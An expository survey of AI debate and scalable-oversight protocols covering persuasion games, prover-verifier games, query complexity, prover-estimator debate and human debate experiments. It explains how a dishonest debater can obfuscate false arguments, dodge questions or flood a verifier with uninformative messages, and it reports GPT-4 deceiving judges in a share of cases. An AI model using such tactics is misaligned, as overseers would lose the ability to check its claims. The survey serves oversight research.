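| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Debater 1 wins by opening with a fact to which debater 2 has no listed reply. For example, if facts 2, 3 and 5 favour debater 1, opening with fact 2 wins, because the listed replies are facts 3 and 5 and debater 2 can show neither. The rule gives the wrong result in three cases. Debater 1 wins undeservedly with only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and loses undeservedly with facts 1, 3 and 5.

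This improvement requires both turn-taking and a listener who interprets each reply in light of the argument it answers. Under the circle rule, the listener makes five errors whether the debaters speak at once or in turn. If debater 1 reveals fact 1 and debater 2 answers with fact 3, the listener can infer that fact 2 also favours debater 1, since debater 2 would otherwise have used it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model is sequential and has the listener interpret replies in this way, so that for some pairs of facts neither is a good reply to the other.

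They suspected that people already reason this way and ran small tests on students at Tel Aviv University. In one, an opponent has shown that education has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can answer with evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok has no bearing on the question. In another, students compared two answers to a report about Tuesday's television, and 69% of the 58 students thought a report about Wednesday's was a better answer than one about Thursday's.

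The advantage of taking turns is small and easily lost. If the listener can only sort the cities into Far Eastern and other, and asks for a reply from the same group, a sequential debate produces seven errors, compared with four for a single speaker with the same groups. Allowing a different kind of statement helps more. If debater 1 can claim that three particular facts are favourable, and debater 2 can win by disproving any one of them, the listener never makes an error, despite seeing proof of at most one fact.

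| Procedure | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One speaker shows any two facts | 10 |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 |
| Both speak at once, best rule | 5 |
| In turn, replies from the same group of cities | 7 |
| In turn, best rule | 3 |
| One debater claims three facts, the other disproves one | 0 |

The last procedure is the closest to AI debate. It needs turns for the same reason as the prime-counting debate.

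### Debaters who choose what evidence to produce

Another branch of economics gives the opposite ranking. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender designs a test before anyone knows how it will turn out, and a decision maker sees the result and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, compare senders who design their tests at the same time with senders who see the earlier designs first. They prove that moving in sequence never produces a more informative outcome, and that with only two possible states of the world the outcome is always less informative or equally informative. They also give a condition under which the senders reveal everything, whatever order they move in.

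Letting people see earlier designs before choosing their own can reduce the information they produce. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug has a 30% chance of working and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. Two sponsors both want approval. One could design a lenient trial that passes every drug that works and three in seven of those that don't. A drug that passes is then exactly 50% likely to work, and the regulator approves the drug 60% of the time. If the sponsors choose in turn, the first chooses the lenient trial and the second adds no information. If they choose at the same time, they could also both choose perfectly accurate trials, because neither gains by being lenient when the other's trial will reveal whether the drug works.

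Hu and Sobel (2018) draw the same contrast in their slides, *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*. Full disclosure is possible when people report simultaneously but generally not when they report in sequence, because people who learn what others have reported have less reason to be open. Hu and Sobel also doubt how convincing the full-disclosure result is when openness goes against the senders' interests. Both sponsors would prefer the lenient trial, and they could still settle on it in the simultaneous game.

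The result changes if the senders are opponents, for example if the second sponsor is replaced by a rival who wants the drug rejected. After the lenient trial, the regulator is exactly at the 50% threshold, and the rival can add a small trial that nearly always moves the regulator just below it. The rival can exploit any doubt the sponsor leaves, so the sponsor does best to run an accurate trial from the start. In *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, Wu (2021) proves more generally that two senders whose payoffs always add up to the same total can settle on revealing the truth even when they move in sequence. Debate has payoffs of this kind, so the main disadvantage of moving in sequence need not apply to it.

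Li and Norman say their model differs from Glazer and Rubinstein's because it puts no limit on how much a sender can convey in one turn, so a later turn has nothing to add. Senders other than the first gain nothing from having more than one turn. The first sender can reveal everything that will come out, because the others affect the outcome only through what they would do if the first held back. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters can show only one fact each, so choosing a relevant one is valuable. They also know the facts already, while Li and Norman's senders commit to a test before they learn its result. A judge who can read only a few short statements from well-informed opponents is closer to Glazer and Rubinstein's listener.

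Both models assume a listener who draws correct conclusions from evidence. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, consider one who updates too little, ending up between the old belief and the correct new one. If the evidence should move this listener from 20% to 80%, they might stop at 50%. A lone sender often gains by revealing information to such a listener in stages, but gains nothing by doing so with a listener who updates correctly. If human judges also update too little, a consultant that controls when it presents evidence can influence them in a way that would not work on an ideal judge.

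### Committing to a strategy

Designing a test in advance is one way of committing to a strategy. Suppose each player chooses a strategy, w₁ or w₂, to make its loss, L₁ or L₂, as small as possible. If both commit at once, a Nash equilibrium requires that:

w₁* minimises L₁(w₁, w₂*), and w₂* minimises L₂(w₁*, w₂).

If player 1 commits first and r(w₁) is player 2's best reply, a Stackelberg equilibrium requires that:

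w₁* minimises L₁(w₁, r(w₁)), and w₂* = r(w₁*).

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) work out how it matters who moves or commits first when one AI system has to convince a weaker one. The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message, and the verifier then states the probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover always argues for yes, so its loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to yes, even when the correct answer is no.

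The prover's message always comes before the verdict, but Anil and colleagues vary the order in which the two sides fix their strategies. They also vary whether the sides learn the question before or after doing so, which gives eight games. A good protocol here is both complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is a good protocol always an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
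|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit at once, then the question | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Question, then both commit at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
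| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

A verifier is trivial if it chooses its strategy after seeing the question. If the question is whether 91 is composite, it can score perfectly by always answering yes, without learning to check a proof.

If the prover commits first, its best choice is to flood the zone, which means sending messages that carry no information. Suppose half of all used cars are sound, and the seller wants buyers to believe that every car is sound. The seller's loss on each car is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that buyers give to "sound". If the seller provides a genuine inspection report for each sound car, buyers will be certain that a car without a report is faulty, and the loss on those cars is infinite. If the seller never provides reports, buyers put the chance at 50% for every car and the average loss is only 1, so the seller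 prefers to provide none. This result depends on how the game penalises the prover. If the seller's score were the average probability that buyers gave to "sound", it would be 50% under either policy.

The coordination problem arises when the verifier and prover commit at the same time. If the verifier ignores messages, the prover has no reason to send useful ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier is right to ignore them, so neither can improve the outcome by changing its strategy alone. A verifier that commits first can avoid this by announcing that it will accept only valid proofs. The prover's best response is then to supply a valid proof whenever one exists.

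A designer can't fix the order of commitment just by deciding whose turn it is to train. Anil and colleagues analyse a small task in which the prover sees a 0 or a 1 and sends a symbol to a verifier that sees nothing else. The prover can send an uninformative symbol but can't send the wrong number. If each side adjusts its strategy as though the other's were fixed, training converges on a good protocol. With the same task and losses, a prover that takes into account how the verifier will adapt learns to send only uninformative symbols. A prover that can anticipate how its verifier will learn might therefore make the feedback less informative, even if the designer meant the two to move simultaneously.

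Anil and colleagues also trained small neural networks on this task, using 16 symbols in all, some informative and some not. They aimed for a Nash equilibrium because Stackelberg equilibria take a lot of computation to find, then tested whether the verifier could safely have committed first. They froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would make it accept a claim. The verifier accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. A comparison verifier, trained with a prover that was always rewarded when the verifier was right, accepted every false claim in the same tests.

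In the second task, a 10 × 10 image contained a single plus sign, red or blue, and the prover always argued for blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it was blue, and the location of the most convincing other patch when it was red. The verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected all false claims from the retrained prover and nearly all of those found by direct search, while the comparison verifier again rejected none. These are the best results from four training runs, on a task where a person could easily have written down the right check. The results show that networks can find such a check for themselves, but not that they could find one for a task that nobody knows how to verify.

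*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also shows that the theoretical guarantee for committing first relies on restrictions on the strategies each side may use, including a prover that never randomises. Without them, a verifier-first equilibrium may not be a good protocol, and vice versa. Equilibria and good protocols match again, up to small approximations, if the two sides exchange several messages and are scored on the worst case instead of the average. But a developer with a finite set of examples can't measure the worst case directly, and the standard method of finding the equilibrium requires a calculation that is impractical for large networks.

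## How many judgements each arrangement needs and how errors spread

Suppose an AI system has carried out a calculation of 1,024 steps. The starting figures are right but the final result is wrong, and a judge wants to find the first wrong step. The judge can look at the state of the calculation after any step, meaning all its figures at that point, and decide in an hour whether it is right. For simplicity, suppose the calculation never recovers, so every state after the first wrong step is wrong.

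If the judge has to choose in advance which states to check, they must check all 1,023 between the start and the end. If they skipped state 300, for example, they could not tell whether the calculation went wrong at step 300 or step 301. With two rounds, the judge can first check every 32nd state, which takes 31 judgements and narrows the search to 32 steps. In the second round, they check the 31 states between those steps.

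| Rounds | States checked in each round | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Reviewers can work in parallel within a round, so each round takes one hour. Adding a second round cuts the total work from 1,023 hours to 62 and adds one hour of waiting. Going from five rounds to ten saves five judgements but doubles the wait. Finding the error takes at least ten judgements, because it could be at any of 1,024 steps and nine yes-or-no answers have only 512 possible combinations.

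### When a judgement is wrong

Now suppose each judgement has a 5% chance of being wrong. The ten-round search succeeds only if all ten answers are right, which has probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A single wrong answer can also lead the judge far from the mistake. If the calculation went wrong at step 300 but the judge approves state 512, the search moves to the second half. Every state there is wrong, so correct answers from then on lead the judge to step 513. With one more judgement, the judge could see that step 513 follows correctly from state 512, and so that an earlier answer was wrong, but not which one.

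Repeating each judgement makes the search much more reliable. If three people check each state independently and the majority decides, each answer is right 99.3% of the time and the whole search succeeds 93% of the time. This takes 30 judgements but no extra waiting, since the three people can work at the same time. With five people per state, the search takes 50 judgements and succeeds 99% of the time.

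A judge who checks all 1,023 states at once will make about 51 errors, but most of them do no harm. The true answers are "right" up to some point and "wrong" from then on, so a lone "wrong" among hundreds of "right" answers is obviously an error. The judge can choose the changeover point that fits the most answers. About four times in five, the correct step is the only best fit, and otherwise the estimate is usually only a few steps off. Even so, 30 judgements in a repeated chain do better than 1,023 in a batch.

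All this assumes that the errors are independent. If three reviewers learned the same wrong formula, they will make the same mistakes, so the majority will be wrong as often as any one of them and the chain's chance of success will stay at 0.60. Neighbouring answers don't help much either, because a shared misunderstanding can affect a whole run of states and look just like a real changeover.

### Reading 23 bits of a debate

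In a debate, the debaters can do the searching. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much the judge still has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read so that the honest debater can force the right verdict. The bits may come from the data in the question or from the transcript, which can be as long as the debaters like. The verifier is adaptive, meaning it can choose what to read next based on what it has already read.

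Suppose that a circuit of 2²⁰ logic gates, about a million, can answer the question. Each gate combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The verifier reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and for each of its inputs. That makes 23 bits in total, and in general:

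bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must be faulty, and if all her values are right, Bob has no faulty gate to name.

The debaters can also trace back through the circuit from its output, taking turns to choose which input to follow, until they reach a single bit of the data. The verifier reads the path and that bit, so the number of bits it reads is the number of layers in the circuit plus one, or 1,001 bits for a million gates in 1,000 layers. The 23-bit method needs only one long statement and one reply, so a judge can read very little even when the debaters take very few turns.

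The paper's main theorem is that a verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that turn-taking debate can settle. PSPACE/poly also allows the judge to use a hint of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length.

To prove one direction, start with the judge in a PSPACE debate, who normally runs a polynomial-length computation on the transcript. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can name a faulty step, so the judge has to read only the step's number and a few more bits. To prove the other direction, note that a verifier that reads only a × log₂ n bits can look at no more than about nᵃ different places, counting every value those bits could take. The debaters can leave out everything else, and the hint can be a table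 of where the verifier looks next.

### Why a fixed reading list doesn't work

These savings disappear if the verifier has to decide in advance what to read. Suppose the question is whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s, and the verifier's list of bits to read leaves out bit 500. Let w and w′ be two strings that differ only in that bit, where the right answer is "no" for w and "yes" for w′.

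Suppose Alice, who argues for "no", says what she would honestly say if the string were w, and Bob says what he would honestly say if it were w′. The same transcript could then come from either string. If the string is w, Alice is honest and Bob is lying, and the reverse is true if it is w′. The verifier reads the same bits and gives the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them, even though one debater is honest. A fixed list therefore has to include every input bit that could change the answer, which here means all one million.

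An adaptive verifier can avoid this because the debaters direct it to the bits in dispute. It has one possible place to look first, two possible places to look second, depending on what it found, then four, and so on. After ℓ reads, these possible places number at most 2^ℓ − 1. Every bit that matters must be among them, so if a million bits matter, the verifier needs at least 20 reads.

Letting the verifier choose at random changes little. By the same argument, a verifier that draws up its list at random after the debate would still have to read a third of the string to keep its error rate below one-third. For adaptive verifiers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that randomness lowers the minimum of log₂ n by at most 3.

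These figures are for bits read, not hours of human judgement, and they assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited or when the judge also has to consult people about values.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can find a faulty gate in Alice's record by checking all million gates. But in a recursive debate, Alice only makes claims about large parts of the argument. Bob has to pick the false one without seeing the details, which he can't do if the argument is obfuscated. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that x is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into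 ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean factoring x, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that.

Alice can do something similar with any statement whose truth is uncertain. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely and makes two claims: that A is true, and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. She can split each of these claims in the same way using other uncertain statements. After ten levels she has 1,024 small claims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater knows which.

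A staged search is then no better than guessing. If Bob has to choose a half at each of ten levels, he reaches the false claim on average once in 1,024 debates. The judge can't take his word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help, since nearly every step in the false argument is correct. Obfuscation came up without prompting in earlier experiments with human debaters. It also affects iterated amplification, where a person may divide an easy question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

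### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to make Alice write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. Bob reads the whole argument and names a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

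The protocol also has a version for judges who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves one out and says that three-quarters of people would agree it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters whether the study has such a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to three-quarters.

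How close Alice's figure has to be to the true probability depends on a number K, which measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the result. If every probability in those answers changes by at most 0.01, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × 0.01. The number of judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed. Even when the number of judgements doesn't grow with the number of steps, it can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the verifier test whether Alice's figure is off by 1/600, using about 20 million samples of a single judgement.

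This version handles raters whose judgements vary at random, but not raters who all make the same mistake. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can still work when the oracle is consistently wrong on some questions.

The bigger limitation is the length of the written argument. A debater defending a piece of software would have to explain why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it was expected to avoid the need for such long arguments.

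### Estimating where the error is

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the argument short by giving Bob an easier job. He now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate there is off by about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains almost nothing. If Bob had to pick the false subclaim himself, he would fail nine times out of ten.

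The protocol also discourages Bob from contradicting his earlier estimates. In each round, it compares his earlier estimate for a claim with what his new estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains the difference if she correctly predicted its direction and loses it if she didn't. In the last round, the protocol compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement instead. The stakes rise every round, so that when an honest Alice exposes Bob's lies, she wins back more than she has lost.

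An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are. Bob could say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each of his estimates is then off by only 1%, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false. This argument has ρ = 100, and Alice has little to gain by attacking any single estimate. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments that aren't stable, so the stability requirement doesn't make the protocol less safe. It does make the protocol less useful, because Alice can't win with a true claim if she can support it only with an unstable argument, and many mathematical proofs may be unstable.

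An error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper. The July 2026 version corrects the error, but the guarantee still applies only on average over many questions, and only in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Bob chooses his strategy after Alice has fixed hers. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

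On nearly every question, the argument must also be stable and Alice must be able to answer all of its subquestions. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if each condition fails on at most about two questions in a million. This is a worst-case guarantee, so training might work under weaker conditions, but the theory doesn't show that it would.

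### Ninety-nine papers

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol works for the same class of stable arguments, but its guarantee holds for every individual question. Suppose the dispute is whether most of the 99 papers in a field support a statistical assumption. A majority is at least 50, and Alice says that 66 do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a paper she lied about. Ten such picks would include a lie about 95% of the time, and he could make them all at once.

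If Alice says that only 50 papers agree, a single lie could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says agree | Fewest lies if the majority claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

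The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, a measure from complexity theory of how easily a few wrong answers can change a conclusion. For a two-thirds majority, ρ approaches 4 as the number of papers grows, and Li and colleagues use 4. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks subclaims with probability proportional to their weights, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a lie.

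The debaters agree on a limit for ρ beforehand. If Alice's argument exceeds it, Bob points this out and she loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim, Alice splits it, and they continue until a person can judge the final claim directly. If Alice's original claim is false, the chance that a debate with d levels exposes a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ.

With five levels and a sensitivity of 4, this chance is at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵). The full tree, with 99 subclaims at each split, has 99⁵ endpoints, about 9.5 billion. Catching a false claim 95% of the time would take about 3,070 debates, each ending with one human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgement but would cover the whole tree, so the newer protocol uses less computation but more human time.

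Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Their lower bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and choose each question based on earlier answers. It counts every time Bob or the judge consults human judgement, including when Bob predicts what a person would say. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ consultations. In the example, with ε = 5%, that is 922 consultations.

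Adaptive questions saved so much work in the 1,024-step calculation because each answer revealed something about hundreds of other states. If state 512 is right, so are all the states before it. The lower bound assumes that every endpoint is a different question and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others, so choosing the order of the questions cleverly saves little work. Real human judgements are related, and a protocol that used these relationships might beat the bound, but nobody has yet shown how to do this with a guarantee.

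### Checking a single system

The debaters may be equally confused, or neither may be honest. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for protocols that need only one AI system, the prover, and found that spot checks can work if the task is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

In the simplest version, the prover lists every question it would ask the oracle, with the answers, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that it can't change any entries later. It then proves that these answers lead to its stated result. The verifier asks the oracle about 2/ε randomly chosen entries. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 1/e², or about 14%. For ε = 1%, this takes 200 judgements whether the list has 10,000 entries or ten million, and reviewers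 can make them all at once. If 66 of 99 papers really agree, any 16 errors would still leave a majority, so about 13 checks are enough.

This version is secure only against a prover that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give one that works against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it needs more oracle queries when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the verifier has to check that the prover asked the right questions as well as that it reported the right answers. With d levels of dependence, the number of queries grows roughly as d/ε instead of 1/ε.

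If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single query at a random point is enough, because a false list would be wrong at almost every point, as with arithmetisation. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to convert a person's judgement into one.

No single-prover method can handle every task. If the result depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 unrelated answers are "yes", one wrong answer changes it, so the verifier has to check them all. The verifier also needs a description of the computation in advance, which rules out tasks that nobody knows how to do. As in the debate protocols, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. Taking the majority answer from several people may make a task more robust to individual slips, but a mistake they all share would still count as the truth.

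*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the assumption that the person checking is always right. A person questions one language model and accepts its claim only after enough checks have passed. Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, c the chance that the person carries it out correctly, and a the chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. With the same values in every round, n checks give these limits:

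- A false claim passes with probability at most [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.
- A true claim passes with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the error limits are 10% for false claims and 20% for true ones, and any number of checks from two to eleven meets both.

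The paper also compares one large check with five small ones that take the same total effort. The task is to verify the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. The person can multiply them again in full, or use a quick test that multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of 0s and 1s. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time.

| Method | Chance of accepting a false claim | Chance of accepting a true claim |
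|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | At most 6.2% | At least 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | At most 3.3% | At least 91.1% |

Only the quick tests meet the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%, but this result depends on a guess about how mentally demanding each method is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as the paper assumes, it also meets both targets and accepts more true claims than the quick tests.

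Small checks work much less well when a false claim has only one flaw. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks a random requirement each time, without keeping track of earlier picks, would need about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, so checking all 100 would be quicker. And if the organiser gets 1% of checks wrong, a perfect schedule might pass all 300 checks only 5% of the time.

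These limits hold even if the reviewer's errors aren't independent, but the reviewer's accuracy must be at least c in every round, whatever the model has output so far. A model that learns which mistakes a reviewer tends to make could push that accuracy below c. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the reviewer, so they don't show what value of c would be safe to assume for a person.

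## Experiments with human debaters and judges

In 2019 a team at the AI company OpenAI began testing how well people can judge debates between other people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team kept changing the rules as each version failed in a new way.

### From free text to simultaneous claims

In each debate, an honest debater defended the right answer and a dishonest one defended a worse answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need more understanding than calculation. One problem is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, but a clever debater can persuade a judge otherwise if the judge doesn't know why.

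At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen nothing, or who had seen one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But crowd workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

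Dishonest debaters dodged questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which points nobody had answered. Dishonest debaters also framed problems misleadingly by breaking them down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true. The honest debater could end up attacking the other side's argument without making one of their own.

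To pin debaters down, the team made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. To keep either side from controlling the frame, or from gaining by speaking first or last, it had both debaters move at the same time. A round then went like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Both write objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections they have received.
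4. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round.

The debate ends at a set depth or when no objection is in dispute, and the judge decides it based on the final round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. The debaters moved simultaneously within each step, but the steps came in sequence because nobody can object to an argument before it is made.

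Focusing on single claims made ambiguity a bigger problem. Debaters couldn't define unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could reinterpret a claim whenever the other side challenged it. The team added cross-examination to prevent this. It then ran into obfuscated arguments, a problem it had not solved.

The team's target was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. It gave no accuracy figure for either the free-text format or the one that replaced it. It had dropped its statistical comparisons because it could improve the rules faster by running debates internally and looking for failures. The work shows that free-text debates with alternating turns can fail even with capable judges. It doesn't show how much simultaneous moves helped, because the team changed the structure of the debate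 at the same time.

### Arguments with no reply, or only one

Later experiments measured accuracy on questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the text and the judge hadn't, which imitates the gap between an expert AI system and its human supervisor.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest simultaneous format, in which writers work independently and don't reply to each other. The writers produced 2,944 arguments, half for right answers and half for wrong ones, each with one to three quotes from the story. The 194 judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. They rotated between seeing the arguments and quotes, the quotes alone, and neither.

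Judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotes and least accurate when they saw neither quotes nor arguments, so the quotes helped but adding the arguments did not. The median judge took 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 without them. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments might have been more useful if they had answered each other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by having writers rebut the original arguments. The researchers selected the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement, again with access to the story. Judges answered once after the first stage and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw only the quotes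 from each stage. Judges could abstain, and in a second version the scoring more strongly rewarded abstaining when unsure.

| Incentive to abstain | Judges saw the story and | Right after first stage | Right after second stage | Wrong after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Quotes | 74.8% | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Weak | Quotes and arguments | 72.8% | 72.2% | 20.7% |
| Strong | Quotes | 63.3% | 66.7% | 13.7% |
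| Strong | Quotes and arguments | 60.6% | 64.7% | 13.3% |

Excluding abstentions, neither the arguments nor the second stage significantly affected accuracy. With the strong incentive, judges were right more often after the second stage, by 3.4 percentage points without the arguments and 4.1 with them. Extra quotes or a second look could therefore explain most of the increase with arguments. With the weak incentive, judges who read arguments were confidently wrong more often and confidently right less often. Neither experiment included consultancy.

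### Separate openings, then turns

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection, but its judges saw only the parts of the story that debaters quoted. The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. In each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right and could ask questions.

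Michael and colleagues settled on this mixed order after pilot debates. Separate openings kept the first speaker from framing the question and forced a dishonest debater to invent a story before seeing the honest debater's. After the openings, the debaters alternated so that the judge could follow a single thread. Michael and colleagues also tried debates in which the judge took no part until the end, but the debaters kept repeating the same points and often stopped before clearing up the judge's basic confusions. These are impressions from pilots, with no accuracy figures for the alternatives.

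Michael and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with human judges, using both people and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to make the arguments. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as each debater.

| Format | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 |
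| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how sure judges were and how often they were right, so an error of 0.11 is a gap of 11 percentage points. Even in debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

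Debate's ten-point advantage over human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. The advantage remained barely significant when they adjusted for who was judging. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate had no advantage, partly because the model was bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

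Michael and colleagues measured judges' effort by length instead of minutes. Debates were 68% as long as consultancies, and sessions averaged about 1,000 words. They also scored judges in a way that charged for each extra round:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they scored worse than if they had said 50% and stopped immediately. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. A judge who gave the right answer only a 5% chance would lose 4.3 points, the same penalty as for 86 extra rounds.

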